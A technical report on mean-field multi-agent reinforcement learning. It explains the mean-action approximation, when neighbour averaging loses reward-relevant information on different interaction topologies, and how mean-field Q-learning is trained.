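# Mean-field approximation in many-agent reinforcement learning, and the interaction topologies where it misses the best policy

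## Many learning agents and the idea of a mean action

Mean-field reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training many agents together. An agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from their results, such as a simulated worker in an organisation or one robot in a swarm. When hundreds of agents share an environment, their actions can combine in too many ways for any learner to consider each combination. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that each agent should consider only the average action of its neighbours. A graph defines each agent's neighbours, which may be the whole population or only a handful. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, compared five such graphs and found that agents trained with the average reached the best joint policy on only one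 of them.

### One learner

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the environment is in some *state* $s$ at each time step, and the agent takes an action $a$. The agent then receives a numerical *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

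The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with an accurate Q-function for the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. In *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, Yang and Wang (2020) trace Q-learning to work by Watkins and Dayan in 1992.

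### Several learners

With several agents the standard model is the *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. All $N$ agents act simultaneously in a shared state. Each has its own reward function, and both the rewards and the next state depend on the *joint action*, the full list $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$ of what everyone did. The Q-function of agent $j$ therefore needs the whole list as input:

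$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = r^j(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v^j(s')\big].$$

Here $r^j$ is agent $j$'s immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $v^j(s')$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from $s'$ onward if all agents keep to their policies.

The difficulty is the length of that list. Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that if every agent has $k$ actions, a full table of Q-values has $k^N$ entries for each state. With 100 agents and three actions each, an agent faces $3^{99}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{47}$, combinations of the others' actions for any one state and any one action of its own. A neural network can replace the table and use less memory, but the agent still has to learn from experience how the combinations differ, and any training run visits only a tiny fraction of them.

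The simplest approach, called independent learning, is to leave the other agents out of the Q-function and treat them as part of the environment. Its weakness is that the environment then keeps changing. If an agent tries a new action and its reward falls, the action may have been bad, or the others may have been experimenting at that moment, and the agent can't tell which from its data. The others are also improving their policies, so an estimate that was once right can become wrong. Stored experience becomes outdated for the same reason, which matters because most modern methods train on it repeatedly. The convergence proofs for single-agent Q-learning assume fixed transition probabilities and rewards, so they don't apply here. Yang and Wang add that independent learners sometimes perform surprisingly well in practice, even without a convergence guarantee.

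### Equilibrium and group optimum

With several reward functions, "the best policy" is ambiguous. A *best response* is a policy that maximizes one agent's expected discounted reward, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The *group optimum* is the joint policy with the highest expected discounted reward summed over all agents.

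A small game shows how much these can differ. Two workers, A and B, each choose between looking after themselves (*self*) and working for their common organisation (*group*). Each cell gives A's reward first and B's second.

| | B: group | B: self |
|---|---|---|
| **A: group** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: self** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each earn more with *self* whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (self, self), with a total reward of 2. The group optimum is (group, group), with a total of 6. If the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner is lowered from 4 to 2, (group, group) also becomes an equilibrium, but (self, self) remains one because neither learner gains by switching alone. An algorithm can therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium, as its proof guarantees, and still earn only a third of the available reward.

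Even specialists can easily confuse these terms. A footnote in Yang and Wang's overview describes Pareto optima, outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, as a subset of Nash equilibria. In the table, (group, group) is a counterexample because it is a Pareto optimum but not a Nash equilibrium.

In this report, *optimal* without qualification means the group optimum, as it does when He and colleagues compare a trained policy with the globally optimal one. In Yang and colleagues' paper, an individual agent's "optimal policy" is instead a best response, and their convergence proof concerns Nash equilibrium.

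### Neighbours and their mean action

A *topology* is a graph that says which agents count as neighbours of which. The neighbours of agent $j$ form its *neighbourhood* $\mathcal{N}(j)$, and their number $N^j$ is the agent's *degree*. Yang and colleagues write each action as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen action and 0 everywhere else. The *mean action* is the average of these vectors over the neighbourhood:

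$$\bar a^j = \frac{1}{N^j}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(j)} a^k.$$

Suppose that an agent has four neighbours and that the available actions are *self*, *balance* and *group*, in that order. Two neighbours choose *self*, one chooses *balance* and one chooses *group*. Then

$$\bar a = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(1,0,0)+(1,0,0)+(0,1,0)+(0,0,1)\big] = (0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25).$$

The result is a vector of proportions: half the neighbours chose *self*, a quarter *balance* and a quarter *group*. Twelve different assignments of actions to the four neighbours produce this vector. The 81 joint actions of four neighbours reduce to 15 mean actions, and the $1.7 \times 10^{47}$ joint actions of 99 neighbours reduce to 5,050. The learner then estimates $Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j)$, where the action part of the input has the same length for any number of agents.

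This simplification can hide relevant actions from the learner in two ways. Averaging removes the record of who took each action, so if one of the four neighbours is a supervisor whose choice matters more than the others', the proportions do not show what the supervisor did. The neighbourhood may also leave out an agent that matters. If the reward depends on a fifth agent outside it, even a complete record of the four neighbours' actions would not tell the learner what that agent did.

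How much an average covers depends on the topology. He and colleagues used five, which differ as follows in a population of 100.

| Topology | Neighbours of an agent | Degree with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Every other agent | 99 |
| Lattice | The agents directly above, below, left and right on a grid | 4 inside a 10 × 10 grid, 3 along its edges, 2 at its corners |
| Circle | One agent on either side | 2 |
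| Tree | The agent's parent and its children, as in a chain of command | 1 at the bottom, usually more higher up |
| Star | The central agent; the centre itself neighbours everyone | 1, except 99 for the centre |

The fully connected graph models a group of employees working on the same project, the tree models an ordinary hierarchy, and the star models an organisation with subsidiary units. He et al. added the lattice and the circle to include graphs with loops. In the fully connected graph, all agents share a single neighbourhood. The other four are *multi-neighbourhood topologies*, connected graphs in which agents have different and often overlapping neighbourhoods. On a circle of 100 agents, each agent averages the actions of its two neighbours and leaves out the other 97 agents.

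Yang and colleagues accept small neighbourhoods because a chain of direct interactions still joins any two agents. They argue that this implicitly preserves global interactions, but it may not be enough to find the optimum. He and colleagues ran their comparison in the Organization domain, a simulated business in which part of the reward depends on what every agent does, whatever the graph. The graph only determines whose actions a mean-field learner averages, so the optimal joint policy is the same on all five topologies. If a learner does worse on the star than on the full graph, it is not because the problem is harder.

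### From magnets to learning agents

The averaging device is more than a century old. In 1907 the physicist Pierre Weiss proposed a model to explain Pierre Curie's measurements of how the magnetism of iron, nickel and magnetite depends on temperature, as *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) recounts. The Ising model, a later and more detailed picture of a magnet, shows the step most clearly. Each site on a lattice carries a spin $\sigma$ that points up (+1) or down (−1), and in a ferromagnet neighbouring spins tend to line up. The spin at site $\mathbf{r}$ feels an external field $h$ plus a contribution of strength $K$ from each nearest neighbour $\mathbf{s}$:

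$$h + K\sum_{\mathbf{s}} \sigma_{\mathbf{s}}.$$

To get the mean-field result, as *Theories of Matter* (2010) explains, one replaces the neighbours' actual spins with their averages $\langle\sigma_{\mathbf{s}}\rangle$. That leaves one spin in a known field, an easy problem with the solution

$$\langle \sigma_{\mathbf{r}} \rangle = \tanh\Big(h + K\sum_{\mathbf{s}} \langle\sigma_{\mathbf{s}}\rangle\Big).$$

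Each spin responds to the average, and the spins together produce that average, so a solution is an average that stays the same after every spin has responded to it.

*An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* describes the agreement between Weiss's model and experiment as remarkable for such a simple model. But the model predicts the wrong critical exponents, which describe how a magnet behaves near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Later work found that this is because Weiss's model is equivalent to one in which every particle interacts with every other, so it in effect treats a lattice as a fully connected graph.

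Mathematicians and control engineers extended the idea to decision-makers in the 2000s. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, studied populations in which each agent has a negligible influence on any other, but the population as a whole has a large one. They looked for a set of individual strategies that are each an optimal response to a "mass effect" and that jointly produce that effect. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, developed a similar theory and named it for its analogy with statistical mechanics. Huang, Caines and Malhamé, in *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle*, brought the theory closer to neighbourhoods by letting each agent give unequal weights to the others, so that it responds to a local aggregate.

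In 2018, Yang and colleagues put the average inside a learning agent's Q-function. Their paper cites a physics textbook for the approximation and includes the Ising model among its test problems. Yang and Wang call this work the first to combine mean-field theory with a multi-agent learning algorithm (Yang is the first author of both works).

### Three meanings of "mean field"

Because of this history, "mean field" now has three different meanings. For Yang and colleagues, it is the mean action, an average over the actual actions of a finite set of neighbours. This average can differ from one agent to the next, and it contains no information about states.

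In a *mean-field game* the average becomes a *population mean field*, the distribution of states or actions over an idealised, infinite population. A representative agent takes this distribution as given and chooses its best response. The solution is an equilibrium in which everyone's best responses produce the same distribution they responded to. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a meeting that starts once 90 per cent of the participants have arrived. Each participant picks an arrival time based on the expected start, weighing lateness against waiting. The arrivals determine the actual start, which in equilibrium matches the expected one.

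*Mean-field control* also works with the population distribution, but a single planner chooses everyone's policy and accounts for its effect on that distribution. A planner for the meeting would count the waiting that late arrivals impose on others, which participants in the game have no incentive to consider, and could choose a different start time. *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games* (2012) shows by example that the control problem and the game can have different solutions. Finding the equilibrium for $N$ players and then letting $N$ grow can give a different result from letting $N$ grow first and then optimising. The gap between the Nash equilibrium and the group optimum in the two-worker game can therefore persist in an infinite population.

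Results for the two population theories do not carry over automatically to neighbourhood averages. Schmidt and Cui (2026) observe in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* that classical mean-field games and mean-field control implicitly assume that everyone interacts with everyone. On a sparse graph, where the average number of neighbours stays bounded as the population grows, each agent interacts with a small group whose make-up varies across the graph. That group is not a representative sample of the population, and even in the infinite limit the population distribution is not enough to determine how the system evolves. Schmidt and Cui therefore treat the neighbour-averaging methods of Yang and colleagues as a separate line of work with its own assumptions. A theorem about mean-field games with a growing population thus gives no guarantee for agents on a circle that each average over two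 neighbours, however many agents there are.

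## Deciding whether an average keeps the information that matters

A mean action is safe to use if it keeps everything about the other agents' actions that affects the learner's reward or the next state. Yang and colleagues justify using a mean action by splitting an agent's value function into pairwise terms, one for each neighbour, and then replacing each neighbour's action with the average. Their conditions are stricter than necessary, because an average also works for many rewards that don't split into pairs. When an average loses important information, the cause is usually visible in the reward function before training.

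### From the joint action to the mean action

Yang and colleagues begin by assuming that agent $j$'s Q-function is an average of terms that each involve the agent and one of its neighbours $k_1, \dots, k_n$, where $n = N^j$:

$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{q^j(s,a^j,a^{k_1}) + \dots + q^j(s,a^j,a^{k_n})}{n}.$$

This is the *pairwise factorisation*. (The paper also writes $Q$ for the pairwise function; lower-case $q$ is used here to keep the two apart.) It is a strong assumption. It leaves out every agent outside the neighbourhood and uses the same function $q^j$ for every neighbour, so it doesn't matter which neighbour took which action. It also adds the neighbours' contributions together, so the effect of one neighbour's cooperation can't depend on whether another cooperates.

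Some problems have this form. In a toy example from the same paper, nine agents sit on a 3 × 3 grid that wraps around at the edges, and each points up or down. An agent's reward is the number of its four neighbours that point the same way as it does, minus 2. If $q^j$ is +2 for a neighbour that agrees and −2 for one that doesn't, the average over the four neighbours equals this reward.

The next step is to write each neighbour's one-hot action as the mean action plus a deviation, $a^k = \bar a^j + \delta^k$. In the earlier example, two neighbours chose *self*, one chose *balance* and one chose *group*, so $\bar a = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$. Each neighbour that chose *self* has the deviation $(0.5, -0.25, -0.25)$. The neighbour that chose *balance* has $(-0.5, 0.75, -0.25)$, and the one that chose *group* has $(-0.5, -0.25, 0.75)$. The four deviations sum to zero, as deviations from an average always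 do.

Taylor's theorem then expands the pairwise function around the mean. Leaving out $s$ and $a^j$, which stay fixed, the term for neighbour $k$ is

$$q(a^k) = q(\bar a) + \nabla q(\bar a)\cdot\delta^k + \tfrac{1}{2}R^k, \qquad R^k = \delta^k\cdot\nabla^2 q(x^k)\cdot\delta^k,$$

where $x^k$ is some point on the line between $\bar a$ and $a^k$. This expression needs values of $q$ at fractional actions, such as half *self* and half *group*, which no single agent can take. Someone has to choose how $q$ extends to those points, and the derivation asks only that the extension be twice differentiable.

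Finally, one averages over the neighbours. The gradient $\nabla q(\bar a)$ is the same in every term, so the first-order part is that gradient times the average deviation, which is zero. What remains is

$$Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) = q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the remainders $R^k$ over the neighbours. Yang and colleagues drop $\bar R$ and keep the first term as the mean-field Q-function.

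### How large the remainder can be

To bound the remainders, Yang and colleagues assume that $q$ is *$M$-smooth*: its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance between two points. The curvature of $q$ then lies between $-M$ and $M$ in every direction, so $|R^k| \le M\lVert\delta^k\rVert^2$. If neighbour $k$ chose action $i$,

$$\lVert\delta^k\rVert^2 = 1 - 2\bar a_i + \sum_m \bar a_m^2 \;\le\; 2(1-\bar a_i) \;\le\; 2,$$

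which puts every remainder in the interval $[-2M, 2M]$. (The paper's appendix prints the length of $\delta^k$ where the squared length belongs, and an equals sign in place of the first $\le$. Neither slip changes the result.)

Since the formula for $Q^j$ halves the average remainder, the total error is at most $M$. The number of neighbours does not appear in this bound. Extra neighbours add extra remainders, and the average of many terms that can each be as large as $2M$ can itself be as large as $2M$. Averaging the exact squared lengths gives a tighter bound, but again without $N^j$ as a separate term:

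$$\big|Q^j(s,\mathbf{a}) - q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)\big| \le \frac{M}{2}\Big(1-\sum_m \bar a_m^2\Big).$$

The bracket is zero when all neighbours agree and largest when they split evenly across the actions. It is 0.625 for the four neighbours above, and would be the same for 4,000 neighbours in the same proportions. Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) derive a similar bound in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, where the error depends on the average deviation from the mean and on the smoothness of the Q-function.

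The deviations can be large and the remainders can all have the same sign, although Yang and colleagues call the deviations small and argue that the remainders tend to cancel among similar neighbours. Suppose the actions are *cooperate* and *defect*, and $q(x) = x_C^2$, where $x_C$ is the *cooperate* component of the action. A cooperating neighbour contributes 1 and a defecting one contributes 0. If half the neighbours cooperate, the average contribution is 0.5, but $q(\bar a) = 0.5^2 = 0.25$. Every remainder equals +0.5, so they do not cancel, and the error is 0.25 regardless of the number of neighbours.

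Later papers still use the argument. *Depthwise Convolution for Multi-Agent Communication with Enhanced Mean-Field Approximation* (2022) repeats the bound, treats the remainder as a fluctuation and drops it. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same factorisation and then the same averaging step.

### Why the averaging step can be exact

The error in the last example comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of function. The function $q(x) = x_C$ also gives 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and at $\bar a$ it gives the correct answer, 0.5.

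The same trick works for any pairwise function with a finite set of actions. For a given state and own action, $q^j$ has one value for each action a neighbour can take; call these values $q_1, \dots, q_D$. Extend the function linearly to fractional actions:

$$q^j(s,a^j,x) = \sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m q_m.$$

At a one-hot vector, the sum equals the correct value. At the mean action, it equals $\sum_m \bar a_m q_m$, which is the average of the neighbours' contributions because $\bar a_m$ is the share of neighbours that took action $m$. If *self*, *balance* and *group* contribute −1, 1 and 3, the four neighbours in the earlier example average $(-1-1+1+3)/4 = 0.5$, and the linear extension gives $0.5(-1) + 0.25(1) + 0.25(3) = 0.5$. The extension has no curvature, so $M = 0$ and every remainder is zero.

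A pairwise Q-function with a shared $q^j$ is therefore an exact function of the mean action. This is also why we can infer little about a trained system from the size of the Taylor remainder. The learner fits $Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$ directly to the rewards it receives, rather than evaluating a pairwise function for each neighbour and averaging the results, and the linear extension is one of the functions it can learn.

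The argument relies on one-hot actions. If the actions are speeds and the learner receives only the average speed, one neighbour at 0 and another at 10 produce the same input as two neighbours at 5. Sorting speeds into categories and averaging the one-hot vectors distinguishes these cases.

He and colleagues treat both the pairwise factorisation and the averaging step as approximations, and say the pairwise step may cause significant error. The linear extension supports their view of the averaging step, but a Q-function that doesn't factorise into pairs may still depend only on the mean action.

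### Symmetric rewards that do not split into pairs

Suppose an agent has four neighbours and receives a reward of 1 when at least three of them cooperate. No pairwise function can reproduce this reward, because each additional cooperator changes a pairwise average by the same amount, while only the third changes the reward.

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
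| Share that cooperates | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Actual reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closest pairwise fit (least squares) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Yet each column of the table has a different mean action. A critic, the learned function that estimates long-run value during training, can therefore represent the reward exactly if it is flexible enough to return 0 for shares up to 0.5 and 1 for shares of 0.75 or more. Pairwise factorisation is sufficient for a mean action to work, but not necessary.

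The general condition is *action anonymity*: rewards and state changes depend on how many agents take each action, and not on which agents do. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, state it in terms of permutations. If $\mathbf{a}^{-j}$ is the list of the others' actions and $\dot{\mathbf{a}}^{-j}$ is the same list with the actions handed out to the agents in a different order, then

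$$r^j(s,a^j,\mathbf{a}^{-j}) = r^j(s,a^j,\dot{\mathbf{a}}^{-j}) \quad\text{and}\quad p(s'\mid s,a^j,\mathbf{a}^{-j}) = p(s'\mid s,a^j,\dot{\mathbf{a}}^{-j}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next state. An agent that sees the state only through noisy observations needs the same property for the observation probabilities. The Q-function then inherits the symmetry, because it is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the order of the actions affects neither.

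Under action anonymity, the counts of each action contain everything the critic needs. A mean action contains the same information when the neighbourhood has a fixed size, since multiplying $\bar a^j$ by $N^j$ gives back the counts. *Deep Sets* (2017) proves more generally that any function of a set that ignores the order of the elements has the form $\rho\big(\sum_x \phi(x)\big)$ for suitable $\phi$ and $\rho$. For neighbours' actions, $\phi$ can be the one-hot encoding, which makes the sum the vector of counts, and the critic has to learn $\rho$.

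One of Yang and colleagues' own test problems falls outside their pairwise assumption in this way. In the Gaussian Squeeze task, each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the shared objective depends on the total $x$:

$$G(x) = x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With $\mu = 400$ and $\sigma = 200$, the objective peaks at a total of about 445. A larger number from one agent raises the objective when the others' total is low and lowers it when their total is high, so the objective isn't a sum of separate contributions from each agent. But if each agent's neighbourhood includes all the other agents and $N$ is fixed, the one-hot mean action determines the others' total exactly, and the critic can represent the objective without error.

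Training may not find such a critic, even though one exists. A critic that is linear in $\bar a^j$ can't represent the threshold reward. A neural network can, but it may smooth out the jump between 0.5 and 0.75, and it will have few examples above the threshold if three neighbours seldom cooperate at the same time during exploration. Complete information doesn't guarantee the group optimum either. In the two-worker game, the mean over one neighbour is that neighbour's action, so averaging loses nothing, but both workers can still settle on *self*.

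### What an average does lose

An agent's *reward scope* is the set of agents whose actions affect its reward. If this set extends beyond the agent's neighbourhood, the mean action is missing information, even if the reward is symmetric. Consider five agents on a circle, where agent 1 has agents 2 and 5 as neighbours and receives a bonus of 1 when at least three of the other four agents cooperate. When agents 2 and 5 both cooperate, agent 1's mean action shows full cooperation, but agent 1 receives the bonus only if at least one of agents 3 and 4 also cooperates. If those two choose independently at random with equal probability, the critic will learn a value of 0.75, which is the average bonus, although the actual bonus is always 0 or 1. The mean-field learners in He and colleagues' study lacked this kind of information on every topology except the fully connected one.

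Agents outside the reward scope can also matter later, because an agent two links away may change the state of a direct neighbour, which then behaves differently at the next step. Schmidt and Cui show for their sparse-graph model that with $T-t$ steps left, an agent's optimal policy depends on everyone within $T-t$ links. On a circle of 100 agents with ten steps to go, that is 20 other agents instead of two. How much the distant agents matter varies by system. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) notes that planning from a small neighbourhood works only in "value-local" systems, roughly those in which a disturbance at one agent has little effect on the long-run value of agents far away.

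An average also loses information when neighbours are not interchangeable. Suppose an agent in a battle has one ally and one enemy next to it. If the ally attacks and the enemy retreats, the mean action is half *attack* and half *retreat*. The mean is the same if the enemy attacks and the ally retreats, although the agent should respond very differently. In the derivation, each neighbour now needs its own pairwise function, and the critic can't work out from a single average which function goes with which action.

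Subramanian and colleagues give a numerical example of such a case. An agent chooses to spin up or down. Matching both of its neighbours A and B earns +2, and matching both C and D earns −2. In the first situation, A and B spin up while C and D spin down, so the agent should spin up. In the second, all four spins are reversed, so the agent should spin down. Two of the four neighbours spin up in both situations, so the mean action is the same. Suppose the agent meets the first situation twice and then the second once. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for spinning up goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.142, and its estimate for spinning down is always the negative of that. It therefore still prefers up in the third round, where spinning up earns −2. If this sequence repeated forever, an agent that always spun up would earn an average of 0.67 per round, while one that could tell the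 situations apart would earn 2.

Keeping one mean for A and B and another for C and D would separate the two situations. Sonu and colleagues use the same idea in a model of police at three protest sites. The outcome depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protestors there are, not on who they are, so the model keeps one set of counts for each type.

Even identical agents may not be interchangeable in a given state. *Homogeneous* agents have the same action set and affect one another in the same way, so nothing changes if two of them swap places. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) formalises this as a swap of two agents' states. Action anonymity is stricter because it requires that nothing change when two agents swap actions but stay where they are. If one of two identical robots is in a doorway and the other is across the hall,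 the way is blocked when the first stops but not when the second does, yet the mean action is the same in both cases. Giving the critic every robot's position doesn't solve the problem, because the mean still doesn't show which position goes with which action. A distribution over position-action pairs would keep that information. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related result for cooperative homogeneous teams: when the agents follow a policy that treats them all alike, an agent's value depends on its own state and the distribution of the other agents' states.

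An average also leaves out the number of neighbours. If putting out a fire takes three firefighters, two neighbours who both fight it are too few and four who all fight it are enough, but the share fighting the fire is 1 in both cases. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves, for networks that average over neighbours in a graph, that a collection of elements has the same mean as the same collection with every element duplicated. Encoding each action before averaging can't fix this, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) also notes, because no encoding of the individual elements makes their mean unique.

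Losing the neighbourhood size doesn't matter if the reward depends only on proportions. If each agent has its own critic and a fixed neighbourhood, the critic can learn the effect of the size as a constant. The loss matters when agents with different numbers of neighbours share one critic network, as the corner and interior agents of a lattice might, or when neighbours come and go. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) studies firefighting robots that leave temporarily to refill their suppressant, so a robot has to consider which of its neighbours are present before it considers what they will do. Adding the neighbourhood size $N^j$ to the critic's input restores the counts.

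A related problem, which Shan Yang points out in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026), is that the mean action is undefined if some neighbours are present but take no action at a given step. Filling the gap with their most recent actions introduces a bias that does not disappear as the population grows. Yang instead replaces the mean action with the distribution of agents over observations, which is defined at every step. Adding an explicit *wait* action is a simpler fix for agents that really do nothing, but it doesn't help with a delivery robot halfway through a trip, because *wait* doesn't record where the robot is going.

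Finally, an *expected* mean action contains less information than the *realised* one, the average of what the neighbours actually did. In the earlier example, the agent earns a reward if at least three of its four neighbours cooperate. If each neighbour cooperates independently with probability 0.5, this happens in five of the 16 equally likely outcomes (four with exactly three cooperators and one with four). But the expected share of cooperators is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75, so putting the expected mean into the reward function gives a reward of zero. The expected mean also leaves out how the neighbours' choices are related. If all four copied the same coin flip, the expected share would still be 0.5, but the agent would earn the reward half the time.

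A pairwise reward is linear in the mean action, so replacing the realised mean with the expected one leaves the expected reward unchanged. For other rewards, one has to average the reward over the possible outcomes. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) does so for an agent with $k$ neighbours by weighting the payoff of each combination of action counts by its multinomial probability. With many independent neighbours, the gap between the expected reward and the reward at the expected mean usually narrows, because the realised mean is rarely far from the expected one. The gap can persist when the expected share of neighbours taking an action is right at a threshold in the reward.

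### Checks before training

These checks need only the reward function and the simulator.

1. List the agents whose actions enter one agent's reward, and those that can change its state within the planning horizon. If important ones are outside the neighbourhood, enlarge the neighbourhood or give the critic that information in another way before worrying about the average.
2. Fix the state and the agent's own action, then swap the actions of two neighbours. If the reward or the distribution of next states changes, use a separate mean for each type or position.
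3. Check whether agents with different degrees share a critic, and whether neighbours can leave or die. If so, and if the reward depends on numbers rather than proportions, add the neighbourhood size to the input.
4. Make sure that every neighbour has a defined action at every step.
5. Find out whether the code passes the critic a realised or an expected mean. An expected mean is safe for pairwise rewards. For a reward with a threshold or a peak, use the realised mean or average over the possible outcomes.
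6. For such a reward, also check that the critic is non-linear in the mean action and that exploration reaches both sides of the threshold or peak.

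## Training agents with mean-field Q-learning

Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) is Q-learning with the neighbours' mean action as an extra input. Each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' actions, which depend in turn on its own, so MF-Q uses the mean action from the previous step. Yang and colleagues' proof that MF-Q converges to a Nash equilibrium has gaps, and two of its conditions on exploration contradict each other.

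### The training loop

Each agent $j$ has a Q-network with weights $\phi^j$, which estimates $Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)$. It also has a *target network*, a copy whose weights $\phi^j_-$ change slowly, so that the Q-network's training targets don't jump after every update.

1. Initialise both networks and give each agent an arbitrary mean action.
2. Let each agent choose an action, using the mean action from the previous step.
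3. Average the neighbours' new actions to get each agent's new mean action.
4. Carry out the joint action, observe the rewards and the next state $s'$, and store $(s, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{r}, s', \bar{\mathbf{a}})$ in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps.
5. Draw a batch of stored steps and compute the target $y^j = r^j + \gamma v^j(s')$ with the target network.
6. Adjust $\phi^j$ to reduce the squared error $\big(y^j - Q^j(s,a^j,\bar a^j)\big)^2$.
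7. Move the target network slightly towards the Q-network, $\phi^j_- \leftarrow \tau\phi^j + (1-\tau)\phi^j_-$ with a small $\tau$, and return to step 2.

If the agent keeps a table instead of a network, steps 5 and 6 become a single update with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q^j_{t+1}(s,a^j,\bar a^j) = (1-\alpha)\,Q^j_t(s,a^j,\bar a^j) + \alpha\big[r^j + \gamma v^j_t(s')\big].$$

The value of the next state averages over the agent's own next action and over the mean action that its neighbours' policies would produce:

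$$v^j_t(s') = \sum_{a^j} \pi^j_t(a^j \mid s',\bar a^j)\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar a^j \sim \pi^{-j}_t}\big[Q^j_t(s',a^j,\bar a^j)\big].$$

The pseudocode reuses the stored mean action in place of the next one instead of computing that expectation. Some later versions also simplify the average over the agent's own actions. For example, *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes the highest Q-value, as ordinary Q-learning does.

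In step 2, each agent follows a *Boltzmann policy*, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely:

$$\pi^j_t(a^j \mid s,\bar a^j) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^j_t(s,a^j,\bar a^j)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^j_t(s,a',\bar a^j)\big)}.$$

Yang and colleagues print this formula with $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$. The minus sign is right for energies, which physical systems minimise, but not for rewards. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and −2 and $\beta = 1$, the formula above picks the better action 98 per cent of the time, and the version with the minus sign picks it 2 per cent. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* prints a plus sign, as does *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a retitled edition of Yang and Wang's overview. The minus sign still appears in newer work, so the sign is worth checking in any implementation.

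Yang and colleagues call $\beta$ a temperature, which is also confusing because increasing $\beta$ reduces randomness, the opposite of what increasing a temperature normally does. Below, temperature means $T = 1/\beta$.

### The 3 × 3 grid

In the up-or-down grid game from the previous section, for example, the reward is the number of agreeing neighbours minus 2. The game has no states, so the update has no next-state value and is just $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$. Each agent keeps ten Q-values, one for each combination of its two actions and the five possible shares of neighbours pointing up.

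Suppose that an agent's value for pointing down when no neighbour points up is 0.82, and that $\alpha = 0.1$. The agent points down, all four neighbours do the same, and the reward is 2. The new value is

$$0.82 + 0.1 \times (2.0 - 0.82) = 0.938,$$

which the paper prints as 0.93. If the same thing happens at the next step, the value becomes

$$0.938 + 0.1 \times (2.0 - 0.938) = 1.0442.$$

Each visit removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate comes within 0.01 of the true value after 46 visits.

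If one neighbour switches to pointing up, the share pointing up becomes 0.25 and the reward for pointing down falls to 1. That experience updates a different entry and does not change the value for a share of zero. Ten entries are easy to fill in this way, but the thousands needed for 99 neighbours are not. This is one reason to use a network, which can apply what it learns at one mean action to similar ones.

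### Acting on an old mean

The network learns the value of an action given the mean action at the same step, but the agent chooses its action using the mean from the previous step, so it can choose badly even with perfect Q-values.

On a larger, 4 × 4 grid, the agents can start in a checkerboard pattern, where each agent's four neighbours point the opposite way. Each agent expects a reward of 2 for joining its neighbours, so it switches. Because all the agents switch at once, they form the reverse checkerboard, and each earns −2. If they always take the action with the highest Q-value, they repeat this forever. Some random exploration can break the pattern, with the drawback that agents sometimes act at random.

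*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* calls the mutual dependence of policy and mean action a "chicken-and-egg problem". Yang and colleagues address it by alternating between computing the mean action from the current policies and updating the policies given that mean, until both settle. Their pseudocode, however, makes only one pass per time step, so the environment has changed state before the next pass.

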